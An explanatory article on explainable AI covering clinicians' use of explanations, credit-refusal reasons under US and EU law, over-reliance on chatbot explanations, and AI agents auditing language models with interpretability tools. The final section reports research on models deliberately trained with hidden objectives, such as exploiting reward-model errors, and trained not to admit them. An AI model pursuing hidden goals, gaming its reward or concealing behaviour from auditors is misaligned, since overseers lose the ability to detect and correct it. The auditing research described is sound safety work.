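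Eight interviewees wanted a combination of explanations. One cardiologist suggested showing the SHAP chart automatically and letting him click to open the counterfactuals when he needed more detail. Haas and colleagues recommend this arrangement, which would keep routine cases quick and reserve the slower explanations for doubtful or critical cases.

Clinicians would have to recognise a doubtful case before they opened the explanation. The evidence cards were also available only on demand. When the advice was wrong, people who had the cards still accepted it in 31 per cent of cases without opening the card or zooming in on the X-ray, so those who most needed the explanation often saw no reason to ask for it.

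An interface could require clinicians to stop and check the advice every time. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites research in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the design prompted a deliberate review. But a review for every patient would take time that the cardiologists say they don't have. A hospital could require a check only when the model is uncertain or when the clinician's first judgement differs from the advice. The second rule would have caught the extreme doses in the intensive-care simulation, because those doctors had written down their own prescriptions first. It would miss cases where the clinician and the model make the same mistake, and it would work only if clinicians recorded a judgement before seeing the advice.

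## Applicants refused credit

Applicants refused credit get an explanation after the decision, from the company that refused them, whereas clinicians see one before they decide. Applicants can use it only to correct a mistake, contest the decision or improve their next application. The lenders in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews did not share their models' explanations with applicants, but US and EU law entitle many applicants to some account of a refusal.

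### What US lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, gives lenders a choice between sending reasons to everyone they refuse and telling each person that she has a right to ask for them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, interprets them in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*.

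A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons it gives for a refusal must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. It doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. If the model scored the age of her car, the notice must list that even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Where the lender also used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose up to four or five key factors that lowered the score. These do not count as reasons for the refusal, so she may receive two different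 lists.

In a circular announced in May 2022, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2022) notes that this applied even to models so opaque that the lender could not identify the reasons. In September 2023 the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its own sample forms if those reasons did not accurately and specifically describe why they had refused someone.

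Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Krieg DeVault says the bureau reasoned that guidance that goes beyond statutes or regulations is unlawful, and that lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens.

The withdrawal removed the explicit federal statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from explaining a refusal. It did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender must still describe the factors it actually scored, which is hard if it does not know what they were.

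### From model scores to reason codes

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, taken either from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants.

Suppose a lender adds up points for five factors and approves anyone who reaches 200. An applicant scores 185.

| Factor | Her record | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
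|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 62 | 22 |
| Card balances | 70% of limits | 30 | 48 | 18 | 50 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 1 year | 20 | 35 | 15 | 36 | 16 |
| Recent credit applications | 3 | 25 | 27 | 2 | 34 | 9 |
| Missed payments | None | 70 | 42 | −28 | 48 | −22 |
| Total | | 185 | 202 | 17 | 230 | 45 |

If the lender gives the applicant two reasons, comparing her with people who barely passed yields card balances and time in her job, while comparing her with all applicants yields income and card balances. The CFPB accepts either comparison, but a lender that gave only two reasons might be leaving out a principal one, since the third-largest shortfall is close in size to the second.

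For a simple points system like this, the shortfalls are SHAP values with the signs reversed, as long as SHAP fills in each missing input without regard to the others. This makes SHAP a natural choice for lenders with more complex models, which have no separate points for each factor. The lender can calculate the attributions, combine related inputs, rank them by how much they lowered the score, and translate the top ones into stock phrases called reason codes.

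The lender still has to choose a comparison group, and other attribution methods may rank the inputs differently. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two methods. It is unclear how a lender could show that similarity for a model whose inputs interact, because such a model has no average points per factor to compare the results with.

### The same refusal as a counterfactual

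The applicant is 15 points short. Suppose any one of three changes would have added exactly 15 points: lowering her card balances to 40 per cent of her limits, reaching three years in her job, or raising her income to $52,000. Each gives her a target, which the list of reasons does not. An applicant told only that her card balances were too high might reduce them to 60 per cent of her limits, reapply and be refused again.

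A target can also mislead her. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, show that both kinds of explanation depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. This applicant can reach three years in her job only by waiting two more years, which doesn't help if she needs the loan now.

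Another assumption is that she can change one thing and leave everything else the same. To earn $52,000 she may have to change employer, which would reset her time in the job. If that lowered her score by 12 points, she would reach only 188 even with the higher income, and would still be refused. A change may also harm her in ways the score doesn't measure. She could clear her card balances with her savings and get the loan, but have nothing left for an emergency.

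The advice is also reliable only while the model stays the same. Suppose she spends six months reducing her balances and reaches 200, but the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 210. She is refused again despite following the advice exactly. The lender could prevent this by guaranteeing approval for a fixed period to anyone who makes the stated change, but it would carry the risk that conditions had worsened.

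Barocas and colleagues add that more of the same change may not improve the applicant's score further, and that the outcome may not be a simple yes or no. A model might score an unused card lower than a lightly used one, so paying off the whole balance could hurt her. She might also be approved at an interest rate she cannot afford.

It is also not obvious which change is the smallest. Software often measures each change relative to how much that input varies in the training data. On that scale, a $12,000 rise might count as no bigger than a 30-point cut in card balances, even though the cut could be far easier for her to make.

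Someone has to choose which change to show the applicant. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous. The three changes here are sufficient reasons, and a real model would have many more. To choose well, the lender would have to know about the applicant's savings, job prospects and family, and collecting that information would intrude on the autonomy that the explanation is meant to respect. Showing her every change would avoid the choice but reveal more of a model the lender wants to keep secret.

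### Explanations chosen by the other side

The lender's freedom to choose an explanation matters more when it gains from the choice. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider a company that wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the person affected nor an examiner can contest. They argue that the company can usually have both, because it can pick among many defensible explanations without falsifying anything.

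Suppose our applicant has been in her job for three years, but the lender recorded only one. With the right figure, she would have scored 200 and got the loan. If the lender compares her with all applicants and gives two reasons, the notice lists income and card balances, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake.

An applicant may have spent three years in her current job while the lender's record shows one. If the lender compares her with people who just passed, the refusal notice mentions time in her current job. But it need not include the figure on record, so she may conclude that the lender considers three years too short. A counterfactual stating that she needed three years instead of one would expose the error. The lender could instead show her a counterfactual about card balances, which would leave the error hidden.

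All of these explanations describe the model accurately, so a rule requiring accuracy does not solve the problem. Bordt, Finck and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations should not be used where interests conflict. That may go too far for lending, since a lender also loses money when a clerical error makes it reject a good customer. The interests conflict more sharply when the applicant suspects discrimination, because an informative explanation could become evidence against the lender.

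### The EU ruling on intelligible explanations

EU courts can require a company to disclose more than it would choose to. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a mobile phone operator's refusal to give a woman a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the woman asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

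A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help decide what the company had to tell the woman. The expert recommended disclosing the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to each of her factors, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

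The Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for them to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company must provide the explanation even if its system is complex.

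For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, but the judgment does not specify which of the many possible ones a company should give, so the applicant with the wrong employment record could still receive the one about card balances.

Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A court can also examine information beyond the explanation the company selected, which the applicant cannot do alone.

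### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, confirms that systems assessing individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk.

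Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date that the Council of the EU (2026) restated when it amended the Act. The amendments postponed many other rules on high-risk systems. The rules for classifying credit-scoring and similar systems as high-risk, and the duties of the companies that supply and use them, now start on 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

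It is uncertain how much Article 86 can help applicants before then. The amending regulation (European Union, 2026) does not list it among the postponed provisions, but a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An applicant assessed by a private lender's older system may therefore have to rely on the GDPR for years.

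### Do applicants use the explanations?

There is little evidence on whether refused applicants understand these notices or act on them. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help applicants, but its commentary cites no study of them. The EU ruling requires explanations to be intelligible, but the court tested none on the public. The evidence from other users is discouraging, since even data scientists and clinicians often misread explanations.

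A useful study would randomly assign refused applicants to receive different kinds of notice, then test whether they could identify errors in their records and state what they needed to change. It would also have to follow them long enough to see who reapplied, who was approved and who could afford the loan. Asking applicants whether the notice was clear would not be enough, as the studies of clinicians showed.

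The duty to explain can be worthwhile even if few people use the explanations. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need explanations to detect mistakes, complain and seek redress, and that the prospect of scrutiny deters companies from using unfair criteria. This is a campaigner's argument rather than a measurement, but the reasoning about mistakes is sound. Suppose a faulty data feed makes a lender refuse 1,000 people, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of noticing and reporting the problem. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

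If one person reports the error and the lender investigates, it could correct all 1,000 cases. A mistake in only one person's file won't be exposed by someone else's report, so that person has to find it herself.

The Court's interpretation in the Austrian case binds national courts throughout the EU, so other applicants can benefit from it without having sued. But it came more than five years after an Austrian court first found that Dun & Bradstreet owed the woman an explanation, and few people would pursue a case over a €10-a-month phone contract for that long.

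Lenders could make errors much easier to find by printing the recorded value beside each reason. BEUC also wants explanations to include the specific data used. An applicant who reads "time in current job: 1 year" can check it against her own employment history without knowing anything about the model. The lender would have to print the value for every factor that substantially lowered her score, because otherwise the notice could omit the figure that is wrong.

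## Chatbot users and explanations in words

Users cannot ask a SHAP chart follow-up questions. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who used LIME or SHAP at work: 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers who studied decisions such as loan approvals. Nearly all wanted to question explanations in conversation, much as they would ask a colleague to justify a diagnosis. One found it "extremely frustrating" to see a single explanation and be unable to follow it up.

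A chatbot would address only some of their complaints. Twenty-four disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, and a chatbot cannot tell them unless someone has measured it. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method, which would save them work but hide a choice between methods suited to different questions. Only 11 said they understood in detail how LIME worked, and none understood any other method that well.

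Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make these conversations possible. A chatbot usually follows its answer to a factual question with supporting details, even when the user hasn't asked for an explanation. It offers these details as evidence that the answer is right, whereas a SHAP chart describes how a model reached its output. Experiments with both kinds of explanation have found that people like the explanations and follow the AI more when given them, including when it is wrong.

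### A chatbot that explains loan decisions

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built roughly what the doctors and policy researchers had asked for and tested it on 306 people recruited online. Each person judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw advice from a model that was right 70 per cent of the time and could change their minds.

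One group saw only the advice. The other four could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts and counterfactuals. The second group used a dashboard, and the third used a scripted chatbot with buttons. The fourth used a scripted chatbot that steered them towards the factors they had relied on in their first decision. The fifth typed questions freely to a chatbot running on the language model GPT-4.

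| Interface | Minutes spent on the study | Accuracy | Agreed with the model | Kept a correct first answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 52 | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot with steering | 45 | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Language-model chatbot | 62 | 63% | 89% | 11% |

People given explanations agreed with the model more often, but the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. They also gave up far more of their own correct answers. The language-model chatbot had the worst effect, significantly worse than the dashboard's. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the averages in the last column are rough, but a fall from 57 to 11 per cent is too large to dismiss.

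The chatbots did not clearly improve understanding either. The paper's abstract says that conversation gave people a better understanding than the dashboard did, but the tests showed no significant difference. People who used the language-model chatbot were the worst at naming the factors that influenced the model most, although they spent the longest on the task.

He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand something better than they do. They did not test this directly, but it would explain why an hour with a fluent assistant made people more compliant but no better informed. More than three quarters of the participants had no background in machine learning. The doctors who asked for dialogue might use it more critically, since they could compare the replies with what they know about medicine.

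### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most people meet explanations in words when they ask a chatbot an ordinary question. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from an invented chatbot called Theta. They wrote the replies in advance with help from real chatbots. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The replies included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

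| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct final answers, averaged over both | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased users' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what explanations are supposed to do. When users saw both an explanation and sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

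Accuracy was low throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. This also explains why people found Theta's wrong answers more convincing than its right ones. The best format depends on how reliable the chatbot is. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered 74 per cent of questions correctly with both explanations and sources, and 69 per cent with sources alone. But with both, they would have caught fewer of Theta's mistakes than with sources alone.

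Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation or sources, 71 per cent wanted to ask one when Theta was right and 65 per cent when it was wrong. With an explanation, the share fell to 28 per cent in both cases. The doctors and policy researchers wanted explanations they could question, but a fluent explanation seems to make many people feel they have nothing left to ask.

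Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or just under half. People agreed with 70 per cent of the self-contradictory answers and 83 per cent of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, although there were only three such questions and they may have differed from the others in other ways. Most people still accepted an answer they could have refuted with simple arithmetic.

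### Whether people open the sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened one for only about a quarter of the replies that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question and answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may explain only part of the difference. Nearly two thirds of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

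Outside experiments, people may click even less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 people in the US. They clicked on a cited source in only about 1 per cent of their visits to Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people interacted with references most on ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22 per cent of the time and clicked about 12 per cent. They were still generally satisfied with the answers.

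A low click rate does not prove over-reliance, since someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg can reasonably skip the sources. But the mere presence of sources can make an answer seem more credible, as several of Theta's users said. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that sources increased trust in answers to factual and technical questions, and that this trust did not always match the quality of the answer. In the experiment described earlier, a citation made physicians much less likely to resist incorrect advice.

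People can also check an answer by questioning the chatbot. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of conversations. When a chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that the user could check, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of their replies. Questioning the chatbot is a weaker check than reading an independent source, because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim.

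About 32 per cent of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. The software that counted these appeals made mistakes, and Biswas and Lin estimate that it correctly detected an appeal in about 21 per cent of answers. The records may be missing some links that users saw, and because they end in October 2025, they may not represent current chatbots. They also don't show whether people opened the links or checked elsewhere.

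Conversations with a lot of checking and disputing were more common in technical help than in help with writing. One plausible reason is that a person who asks how to fix a computer can try the suggestion and see whether it works.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent chatbots write out reasoning steps before they answer, and some show users this text or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether the text helps people who cannot solve a problem themselves. High-school graduates judged answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, in one of five formats, and 25 people saw each format.

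| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The abstract says that reasoning text made people accept answers whether or not they were correct, but in the table it raised acceptance only of right answers. The paper also calls arguments for and against the only format that helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, although the summary improved both figures too. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance could account for differences of several points. Arguments for and against look promising but need a larger test.

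People's opinions of the reasoning text did not reliably show whether it helped them. When they found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87 per cent of answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. The study did not record how much of the text they read. Palod and colleagues also cite recent evidence that written reasoning may not faithfully describe the model's computation. But in a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 people took ChatGPT's explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers.

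People who become more sceptical of a chatbot do not always rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects each claim in a chatbot's answer about academic research to evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the chatbot less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Some participants made few edits to the chatbot's text because they were short of time.

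### The cost of checking

People may skip an explanation because reading it takes effort and accepting the answer does not. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In a simplified version of this account, checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c,

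where p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L is what she would lose by accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an error that would cost her £20, checking is worth up to £2 of her time. The formula assumes that checking would reveal any error.

A fluent explanation can make the user more confident (lower p) without making the answer easier to check (lower c), so she has less reason to check it. This would explain why Theta's explanations made people more confident and less likely to ask questions. An explanation that lowers c should give her more reason to check.

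Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five maze experiments with a total of 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the real one. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent, suggested an exit. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

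The highlighted path reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50. In small mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the path saved them almost no effort. In medium mazes, there was no clear reduction. These results fit the idea that an explanation helps when checking it is much easier than doing the task.

In another experiment, the same path was written as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". People over-relied more with the written directions than with the highlighted path, and about as much as people with no explanation. Both formats contained the information needed to catch the error, but people reading the directions had to match each one to a step in the maze. A chatbot's paragraph is easier to read than a list of turns, but checking it can take just as much work if the reader has to compare each claim with a document.

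The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In a separate experiment, raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, as the formula predicts when L rises. People can therefore catch mistakes even when an explanation is present, if checking is easy enough or matters enough to them.

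### A maze path and a medical claim

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue more broadly that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. The aim is for a person and an AI to do better together than either could alone.

Suppose a user is right 70 per cent of the time and a chatbot 60 per cent. If she can recognise every correct answer from its explanation, she can accept those and work out the rest herself. If she is equally good at the questions the chatbot gets wrong, her accuracy will be

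0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88, or 88 per cent.

A chatbot that is less accurate than its user can still help her a lot if she has some way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Otherwise, she would do better to ignore it.

A user can do this kind of checking on a maze path because everything she needs is in front of her. Finding the exit may take a long search, but she can trace a proposed path and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the route is wrong, though another route might still lead to the same exit. If the task were to find the nearest of three exits, a valid path to one of them would not show that it was the nearest. She would need to see the shortest path to each.

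Suppose a chatbot says that a patient can safely take two medicines together because the body breaks them down in different ways. The patient may understand the explanation, but she cannot inspect her own metabolism, and a false explanation could sound just as sensible. To check it, she would have to consult a pharmacist or a reliable reference. A link to an official leaflet would help only if she opened it, found the relevant passage and understood it. The evidence cards for chest X-rays were easier to check, more like the maze path, because they pointed to a sign in an image that the clinician already had on screen.

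Many decisions have no answer that anyone can check at the time. An explanation can show a judge the facts behind a prediction that someone will commit another crime, but no one can know yet whether the person will. The explanation may still expose an obviously bad reason, but Fok and Weld point out that this seldom helps much, because a wrong answer often has a plausible reason. As with the biased heat maps, spotting a bad reason also doesn't tell the user the right answer.

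For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it more important that the user can check the answer than that the explanation is faithful to how the AI reached it. An AI solving a maze could guess the right exit and draw a valid path to it afterwards. The path would not describe how the AI chose the exit, but the user could still check the answer with it.

Fok and Weld support their case with 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these did not allow verification. None of the 24 clearly showed that explanations helped people and AI do better together than either alone, although three were ambiguous. In the other five, the explanations allowed verification, and people and AI together did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but they classified the studies themselves after the results were public, and five successes are not many. The Theta experiment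 also shows that a checkable explanation isn't enough by itself, since most people accepted the claim about Brazil even with the figures that refuted it in front of them.

### Making users think first

If people skip checks they could make, a designer can try to force them to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that medicine and aviation already use such measures, such as checklists and a required pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three versions with an AI. Users had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

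The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right three quarters of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. When it was wrong, people who saw its advice from the start removed the ingredient it suggested 64 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, that fell to 48 per cent, and the share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. That was still below the 49 per cent for people who had no AI in the same cases.

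Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with the forcing designs, 56 per cent with the AI but no forcing, and 42 per cent with no AI. The published figures imply that people who had to think first did slightly worse when the AI was right, which would have cancelled most of their gain when it was wrong. Forcing is therefore most useful where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

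People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. People who coped best with the AI's mistakes tended to like and trust the system less. A company that chose its chatbot's design by customer satisfaction could easily end up with one that encourages over-reliance.

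The benefits may also be uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work found the best complete substitution 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent of the time without it. Among people who enjoy such work less, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove.

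Later studies give more reason for caution. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, everyone decided before seeing the advice, yet people given explanations still abandoned many correct answers. Steering the conversation towards participants' own reasons did not significantly help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on these judgements, and they worked especially poorly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

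A forced pause gives people time to think but nothing to check the answer against. Fok and Weld suggest that easily verified explanations could make forcing more effective by reducing the effort it demands. A chatbot could, for instance, ask for the user's own answer first and then show the exact sentence in a source that supports or contradicts it. The user would still have to judge whether the source was reliable, but she would not have to search the whole document.

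## AI agents using interpretability tools to audit models

AI companies audit language models before release to find unintended behaviour, such as flattering users or pursuing a hidden goal. Audits take researchers a lot of time, so companies have begun giving some of the work to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and decide what to try next. An auditing agent can question the model under test and use interpretability tools to read its internal activity.

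Researchers can more easily measure how much a tool helps when its user is an AI agent. Only three analysts were available for the fraud experiments, but an agent can repeat an audit thousands of times from the same starting point, with and without the tool. Tools that read a model's internals have helped agents in some audits of models with planted behaviours. They did not help when agents had to predict what caused behaviour that nobody had planted.

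### Tools that read internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). The activation carries information about the text and about what the model is likely to write next, but nobody can read it directly.

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few features from a large fixed list. It learns the list by reconstructing many activations, using only a few features for each. A separate language model then labels each feature, usually by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. An agent using the tool might see labels such as "AI governance and oversight". The tool can miss a concept that was rare in the texts it learned from.

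An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations, such as whether that model is treating a conversation as a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained some oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 per cent. The oracles also confidently made things up. One gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks.

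A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. It consists of two language models. The first turns the activation h into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, producing ĥ. Training makes the two as similar as possible, and the score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation and ‖ ‖² is squared distance. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

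The tool can score well even when its text is false. Its first model is initially trained on another model's guesses about what an activation contains. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when researchers replaced these guesses with implausible statements, the finished tool rebuilt activations nearly as well, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, false details usually still fitted the general topic. They trust themes that recur across neighbouring tokens more than single claims. The tool also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on all of a long conversation is impractical.

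### The auditing game of 2025

The best early evidence for these tools came from a game first played by people. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The model had learned about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and it exploited those errors. For instance, it would add chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

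Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, the fourth had only ordinary access to the model, and a later analysis found that the most effective techniques were searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of its runs. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic described interpretability tools and searching the training data as key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other tasks.

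Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with the sparse autoencoder when it was trained on the same data as the target model, including invented documents about the reward models' errors, but failed when it was trained on data without those documents. The tool may therefore have worked partly by letting agents search the training data indirectly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the game with a newer agent and with tools trained only on general data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Without access to the target's training data, the agent found the objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural-language autoencoders and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). This improvement was measured on only one model. Agents that could search only the part of the training data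 that contained the invented documents did well without any tool for reading the model's internals, and adding one did not help.

### AuditBench

One auditing game cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation. They taught some models the behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations. They then trained all the models not to admit to it, some more effectively than others.

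The agent ran on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model under test. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had one extra tool. It audited every model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits. At the end of each audit, it listed up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
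|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose first words are fixed, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

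The table uses figures from the revised paper by Sheshadri and colleagues, who had reported about 37 per cent for chat alone when they announced the benchmark in March 2026. In the three most successful configurations, a second language model wrote varied prompts, ran the target on them and gave the agent the results, without examining the target's internals.

Five of the tools used the target's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens read it, while the other two altered it to change the target's answers. The logit lens translates activations partway through the calculation into the words they would produce at that point. On the easiest models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On the models trained more effectively not to confess, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

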